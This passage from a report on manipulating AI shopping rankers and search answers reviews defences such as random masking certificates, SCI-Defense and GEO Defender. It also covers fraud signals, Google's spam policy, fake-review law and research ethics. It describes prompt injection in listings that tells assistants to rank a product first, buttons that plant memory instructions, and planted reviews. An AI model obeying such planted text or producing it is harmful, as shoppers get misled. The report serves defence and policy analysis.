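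Adding altered examples to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered machine-written statements about minority groups from zero to 58.9%, without lowering its accuracy on unaltered ones. On human-written comments, the same method lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 94.5% to 83.6%. The altered texts in these comparisons were made to fool the original classifiers, so an attacker who searched for new alterations against a retrained classifier might fool it more often.

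### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no edit of a given size can change the result, whatever the attacker knows. One way to get one is to run the system on many copies of the text, each with most of the text hidden at random, and take a vote among the results.

Hiding words at random can limit how much a seller gains by changing a few of them. Suppose a kettle listing has 50 words. The system hides 45 at random, uses the ranker to judge whether the remaining five make the kettle look better than a rival's, and repeats this thousands of times. Each judgment counts as one vote, and the kettle needs a majority to win. The original listing gets 3% of the votes. If the seller then replaces five words, none of the new words is visible in 58% of the masked copies, so those votes can't change. The seller can gain at most 42 percentage points, for a total of 45%,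 so the kettle still loses.

If the seller replaces 15 words, only 15% of the copies show none of the new words, so the kettle could win as many as 88% of the votes and the guarantee no longer holds. Hiding all but one word in each copy would restore the guarantee, because 70% of the copies would then show none of the new words, but one word gives the ranker little information about the kettle.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search models that compare documents in pairs. It certified over 20% of candidate documents in the top ten positions against edits to up to 30% of their content. The rest have no guarantee, although they aren't necessarily easy to manipulate. A platform using this method also has to run its ranker many times per document.

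Certificates are unusual among these defences because knowing about them doesn't help an attacker who stays within the certified limit. But someone who controls the whole listing has no reason to stay within that limit, and many of the rewrites in GEO-Bench replaced the entire description.

### Limiting what one text can do

A platform can also design the ranking so that a manipulated text gains little even if nobody detects it. The simplest way is to alter every description before ranking, either by having a language model rewrite it in neutral language or by cutting it to a fixed length. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with SCI-Defense, which moves flagged items to the bottom of the list.

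| Defence | Successful attacks blocked (of 105) | Honest listings altered or demoted | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 98 | 100% | 43 |
| Cutting to 500 characters | 104 | 100% | 48 |
| SCI-Defense | 104 | 1.6% | 6 |

The paper gives the last column as a share of all 1,078 honest listings (4.0%, 4.5% and 0.6%), which makes the harm look small. The 120 queries had only 360 places in the top three, so rewriting displaced at least 12% of the honest listings that held one, and cutting displaced at least 13%.

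Which defence works best depends on the attack. Of 51 manipulative rewrites that had reached the top three, neutral rewriting blocked 35, cutting listings to a length limit blocked 30, and SCI-Defense blocked 10. Neutral rewriting and cutting treat every listing the same way, so they work on attacks that a detector doesn't recognise. But they also removed most of the 44 sellers who had reached the top three by honestly improving their style, while SCI-Defense removed none. Sellers can adapt to a length limit by putting their strongest claim first, and a neutral rewrite may keep an invented test result because it is stated as a fact.

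*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes GEO Defender, which works on both the ranking and the answer. It leaves an existing reranker unchanged and trains an adjustment to its scores from pairs of documents. In some pairs, a relevant honest document should outrank a manipulated one. In others, a different honest document should outrank the manipulated one, which gives other useful sources a chance to reach the model that writes the answer. For that model, GEO Defender builds a library of lessons by comparing cases where the defence failed with cases where it worked, so the model needs no retraining. The score adjustment still learns from attacks that its developers constructed, so unfamiliar attacks could be a problem here too.

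A platform could also ignore a claim until several independent sources support it. A single planted forum comment would then have no effect. But independence is hard to establish, since an agency can publish the same praise on many clients' websites.

### Traces outside the text

Manipulated text is easier to detect in research than in commerce, partly because researchers work with labelled edits, usually paired with the originals, and one program has made hundreds of them in the same way. A competitor's text has no label or original to compare it with, and it may differ from honest marketing only in being false. The competitor can also change methods once listings start being removed, which would make last year's training data misleading.

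A commercial campaign has to last, however, and it leaves traces that a laboratory edit doesn't. The best evidence on this comes from fake reviews. One sign is the shared group of reviewers in the research that Nautilus described, which a platform can detect without reading the reviews. If two kettles each have 200 reviewers drawn at random from a million customers, they should share 0.04 reviewers on average (200 × 200 / 1,000,000). Thirty in common would be very hard to explain by chance. People who buy one kitchen appliance often buy others, so the fair comparison is with the overlap between similar products.

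Timing is another signal, as with the surge of reviews in the Amazon study. A successful advertisement or a price cut can also cause a surge, so a surge is weak evidence by itself. The burst of posts that Liu and colleagues paid for was more conspicuous, but it was spread over several sites, so no single site would have had all the posts.

Payments would be stronger evidence, but they are harder to find. In the Amazon study, sellers made their offers in private Facebook groups. If a seller refunded the customer outside the marketplace, the marketplace's own records would show only an ordinary purchase.

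Repeated wording can link texts posted by different accounts. The fake reviews on Amazon and the injected instructions on the web both repeated wording in this way. But honest sellers also copy the manufacturer's description, and customers who use the same chatbot to edit their reviews may end up with similar phrases.

These signals are most useful in combination with the text. Suppose the marketplace in the base-rate example acts only when its text detector flags a listing and the seller's account also looks suspicious, as half of manipulators' accounts and 2% of honest sellers' accounts do. If the two signals are independent, correct flags fall from 1,200 to 600 and false ones from 5,880 to about 118, so 84% of flags are now correct. However, the marketplace misses 1,400 manipulated listings instead of 800. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an honest seller running a big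 sales campaign could easily trigger both signals.

Attackers can adapt to behavioural checks by using more accounts and working more slowly, but this takes more resources than changing a few words and delays their sales. The evidence is mostly about reviews. It is unclear how well the same signals would expose a merchant who rewrites one listing for an LLM ranker, since that merchant needs no extra accounts or burst of activity.

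### Finding out who planted a text

SCI-Defense identifies the listing and the technique that triggered the flag, which Yu and colleagues describe as naming the culprit. For a seller's own listing, this is usually enough to tell who is responsible, because the seller controls the account. For a review, a forum comment or a page on another site, it shows who might benefit from the text but not who wrote it.

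Suppose several reviews claim that the best-selling kettle leaks. If the market has ten sellers, the other nine all gain if the leader loses sales. The platform then finds the same phrases in posts praising three of the nine, and learns that these three use the same agency. That makes them the obvious suspects, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, ordered the reviews. The agency may have acted without asking its clients, or a fourth seller could have copied the phrases to throw suspicion on them. The reviewers could even be real customers who bought kettles from a faulty batch.

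Planted praise is hard to trace. The seller who benefits is the most likely author, but an enthusiastic customer may have written it, or a rival trying to get the seller punished. Writing style is a poor clue because one person can use a language model to produce reviews in many different styles.

Different companies also hold the records that would settle the question. A forum may know which accounts posted from the same connection, a marketplace knows who owns each seller account, and a payment company knows who paid the agency. The company that runs the shopping assistant may have none of these records and see only the finished page.

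A platform can discount planted text without knowing who wrote it. Removing false praise takes away whatever the seller gained from it, but punishing the seller requires evidence that connects them to the text, such as a payment or a shared login.

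## Penalties, consumer law and the legal position of researchers

Google's spam policies penalise sites, whoever wrote the text on them. The law penalises people and companies, and it is clearest about fake reviews.

### Google's spam policies

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. In *Latest documentation updates*, a log of changes to its advice for site owners, Google said this clarified that its existing policies also apply to AI answers. The same day, Google published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features.

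Google doesn't define "manipulate", so site owners have to judge from its list of spam practices whether their optimisation counts as manipulation. Several of the listed practices match techniques described in earlier sections.

| Text | Closest practice on Google's list |
|---|---|
| An instruction to a model that visitors can't see | Hidden text |
| A likely search query repeated until it sounds unnatural | Keyword stuffing |
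| Hundreds of generated pages that add nothing for readers | Scaled content abuse |
| A promotional post in somebody else's forum | User-generated spam |
| An invented test result in plain view | Possibly scam and fraud, which includes deliberately false information about a business |
| A true description rewritten in a confident tone | None |

The list isn't exhaustive, and Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects. For example, a visible instruction to an AI assistant to rank a kettle first isn't on the list but fits the general definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers attacks on a rival, because it mostly concerns getting content featured prominently.

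Google may demote a site that violates its policies or remove it from search results. It finds violations through automated systems and human reviewers, who can impose a "manual action". If a site keeps trying to get around the policies, Google may also exclude it from features such as Top Stories and remove more of its pages. These sanctions affect only the traffic a merchant gets through Google.

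Since April 2026, Google has allowed its staff to base manual actions on spam reports from the public. This helps honest sellers who notice a rival cheating, but it could also help a seller who plants praise for a rival and then reports it as spam.

The first spam update after the policy change ran from 24 to 26 June. Google announced no new policies with it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026), and called it "a normal spam update", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). Another followed from 18 to 21 August, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). Google didn't mention AI answers in either announcement, so the updates aren't evidence that it has started penalising people who manipulate those answers. The owner of a site that lost traffic in those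 weeks can't tell from the date alone which rule the site broke.

Penalties can also depend on where the searcher is. Google's site reputation policy covers third-party material that a site publishes mainly so it can benefit from the site's good ranking. The policy could apply when an agency places praise for one client on another client's website. But since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this policy have not affected results shown in the European Economic Area, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026). For those results, Google may instead rank the part of the site containing the material separately from the rest.

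The site reputation policy makes an exception for forums and comment sections. Google treats promotional posts there as user-generated spam and expects the host to prevent them. Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* has long advised hosts to keep new users' posts out of search results until those users earn a reputation, and to have a person approve suspicious posts.

In October 2026, Google extended this guidance to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. It now advises hosts to keep pages out of search by default if users made them only to share by link, and to watch for warning signs, such as a few users creating a large share of the public pages (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*).

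This advice is less useful when a seller adds a comment to a popular thread, as Zhang and colleagues simulated. The tag that keeps a page out of search applies to the whole page, so a forum would have to remove the entire thread from search to hide one comment. If the forum does nothing, Google may penalise the forum's site, while the seller who planted the comment may lose only a forum account.

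### Amazon's rules for sellers

Amazon deals with sabotage more directly than Google does. Amazon's code of conduct forbids sellers from influencing customers' reviews or damaging another seller's listings or ratings. Sellers also may not review their own products or a competitor's. Amazon can delete a product's reviews, remove the product, withhold the seller's money and close the account permanently.

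The code also has a general rule requiring sellers to act fairly and not misuse Amazon's services. Amazon could probably use it against a seller who hid instructions for Amazon's shopping assistant in a listing, even if everything customers could read in the listing was true.

### Laws against fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. According to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, it bans fake reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what they thought of it. A business is liable if it knew or should have known that a review was false. It also may not offer rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative.

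The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, the seller in the earlier example who planted 15 reviews praising a kettle's handle could owe up to $796,320.

The rule also bans companies from presenting websites they control as independent sources of reviews or rankings, according to Mondaq's *Early Reviews Are In*. This could apply to a kettle maker that secretly runs a "best kettles" site to influence shopping assistants. It may not apply to the hot tub company discussed two sections earlier, because the sites that praised it belonged to other clients of its agency.

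The FTC first used the rule publicly on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. It had not found that any of them had broken the rule, according to Mondaq's *FTC Warns Companies Of Potential Violations Of The Consumer Review Rule*, but it gave them five days to respond.

Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) compares two lawsuits that followed in October 2026. The FTC accuses Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, of having employees post fake reviews and paying other people to write more. Some of the people it paid were rideshare drivers, who allegedly photographed the company's paperwork in different places to suggest it had worked there. Two of the counts rely on the review rule.

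The FTC also accuses GovAssist, which sold passport services, of promoting itself with fake reviews, but doesn't identify in its complaint who wrote or bought them. Legal 500 explains that the rule's fake-review provisions apply only to people who write, create, buy or sell such reviews. The FTC therefore relied on its older, general power to act against deceptive practices. A seller who benefits from planted reviews may similarly escape the rule if nobody can prove who ordered them.

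Larger settlements don't necessarily show how heavily review manipulation is penalized, because they can cover other claims too. In November 2026, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims about suppressing negative reviews, shipping promises, customer service and supply chains, according to Newsroom America.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and from hiding that they paid for a review. A fake review claims to describe a genuine experience but doesn't, so the ban covers attacks on rivals as well as praise. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out.

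These provisions took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company without going to court first. Google and Amazon each promised the regulator in 2025 to do more against fake reviews, after investigations under the previous law. The regulator's first cases under its new powers, opened in November 2025, concerned pricing.

Since May 2022, fake reviews have been on the EU's list of banned commercial practices. Traders may not submit false reviews to promote products, commission others to do so, or claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce these rules, so the amount of enforcement varies between countries.

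China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, also bans businesses from organising fake reviews to help other businesses mislead customers. A marketing company like the one Liu and colleagues paid $14 could therefore be liable if it did the same for a real product.

### Text that deceives only the model

An invented test result in a kettle listing is a false statement to shoppers, so ordinary advertising law covers it even if the seller wrote it mainly for an AI ranker. A listing is harder to judge if its claims are all true but it contains a hidden instruction to recommend the kettle. Shoppers never see the instruction, and because it isn't a review, none of the specific bans on fake reviews clearly applies.

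A regulator would have to use a more general rule.

| | Maximum penalty for fake reviews | General rule that might cover a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| US | $53,088 per violation | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| UK | 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher | Ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' decisions |
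| EU | In coordinated cross-border cases, each country must allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Largely the same as in the UK |

The European and British rules seem to fit better, because they cover a trader's conduct as well as its statements. A regulator could argue that no honest seller secretly instructs a shopper's AI assistant, and that the shopper bought a kettle they would not otherwise have bought. The seller could reply that the kettle was as described and that the assistant might have recommended it anyway. The regulator would then need evidence that the instruction was likely to change what people bought, and evidence from a different model or prompt might not be convincing.

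In the US, the FTC could argue that the shopper was misled into thinking the assistant's recommendation was impartial. But the seller did not make the recommendation, or any claim about how the assistant chose the product.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported are probably an easier target for consumer law, because the label doesn't mention that the button also tells the assistant to store something in its memory. The label misleads consumers whether or not the assistant follows that instruction.

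### What researchers may do

UK and EU consumer law applies to traders, so it rarely restricts an academic who promotes a product that nobody can buy. Terms of service are a more immediate problem. Google's policies forbid automated queries without its express permission, including those that only check rankings. A researcher who wanted to track the results of 100 searches four times a day for a month would need 12,000 queries, too many to run by hand. A paid interface may permit automated queries but return different results from those ordinary users see.

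Breaking a website's terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and a US federal court held that violating the sites' terms wouldn't by itself break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That research must be carried out in a way designed to avoid harming the public, so planting false advice on a live site might not qualify. The platform can still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether access was authorised, and Parliament passed the Act without a specific defence for researchers.

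Forum users may object even when an experiment is legal. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to test how persuasive the comments were. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Deleting planted text doesn't always end the harm, because an AI search tool may keep citing it, as Doubao did with Liu and colleagues' articles. Researchers therefore choose harmless subjects or keep the text off the web, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues also did not target commercial agents, for ethical reasons. Journalists have sometimes gone further. Gizmodo mentions a BBC reporter who got an invented claim into real AI answers.

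Researchers who find a weakness in a commercial system usually warn the company before publishing; Nestaas and colleagues gave 90 days' notice. The practice comes from software security, where the company can use the time to fix a specific bug. A search company can block a specific injected instruction in 90 days, but it can't patch its model's general tendency to treat confident product claims as true. Publishing may then teach sellers a method that still works, but if researchers don't publish, shoppers won't know about it.

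### How these limits affect the evidence

In a simulation, planted text doesn't have to get past moderators or a search engine, so the success rate is closer to the chance that the last step works than that a whole campaign does.

Testing with invented products can bias the results in either direction. Manipulation looks easier when nobody else has written about the subject, and harder when models prefer familiar brands, as they did in Chu and Hou's first test. A real but little-known kettle would have some reviews and name recognition, so neither kind of test reliably estimates how easy manipulation would be for it.

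These experiments use invented products, so they also can't measure sales or customer complaints. Court cases may eventually supply some of this information. The complaint against Digital Forensics already describes who allegedly wrote the fake reviews and how, which outsiders could hardly have learned from the reviews alone. But regulators choose cases they expect to win, often against outright scams, so the defendants may not resemble ordinary merchants.

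Researchers could also work with a merchant who volunteers a real product. They could switch at random between two truthful descriptions and compare sales, without deceiving anyone. That would measure how honest optimisation affects sales in a real market, but not what a seller could earn from false claims.
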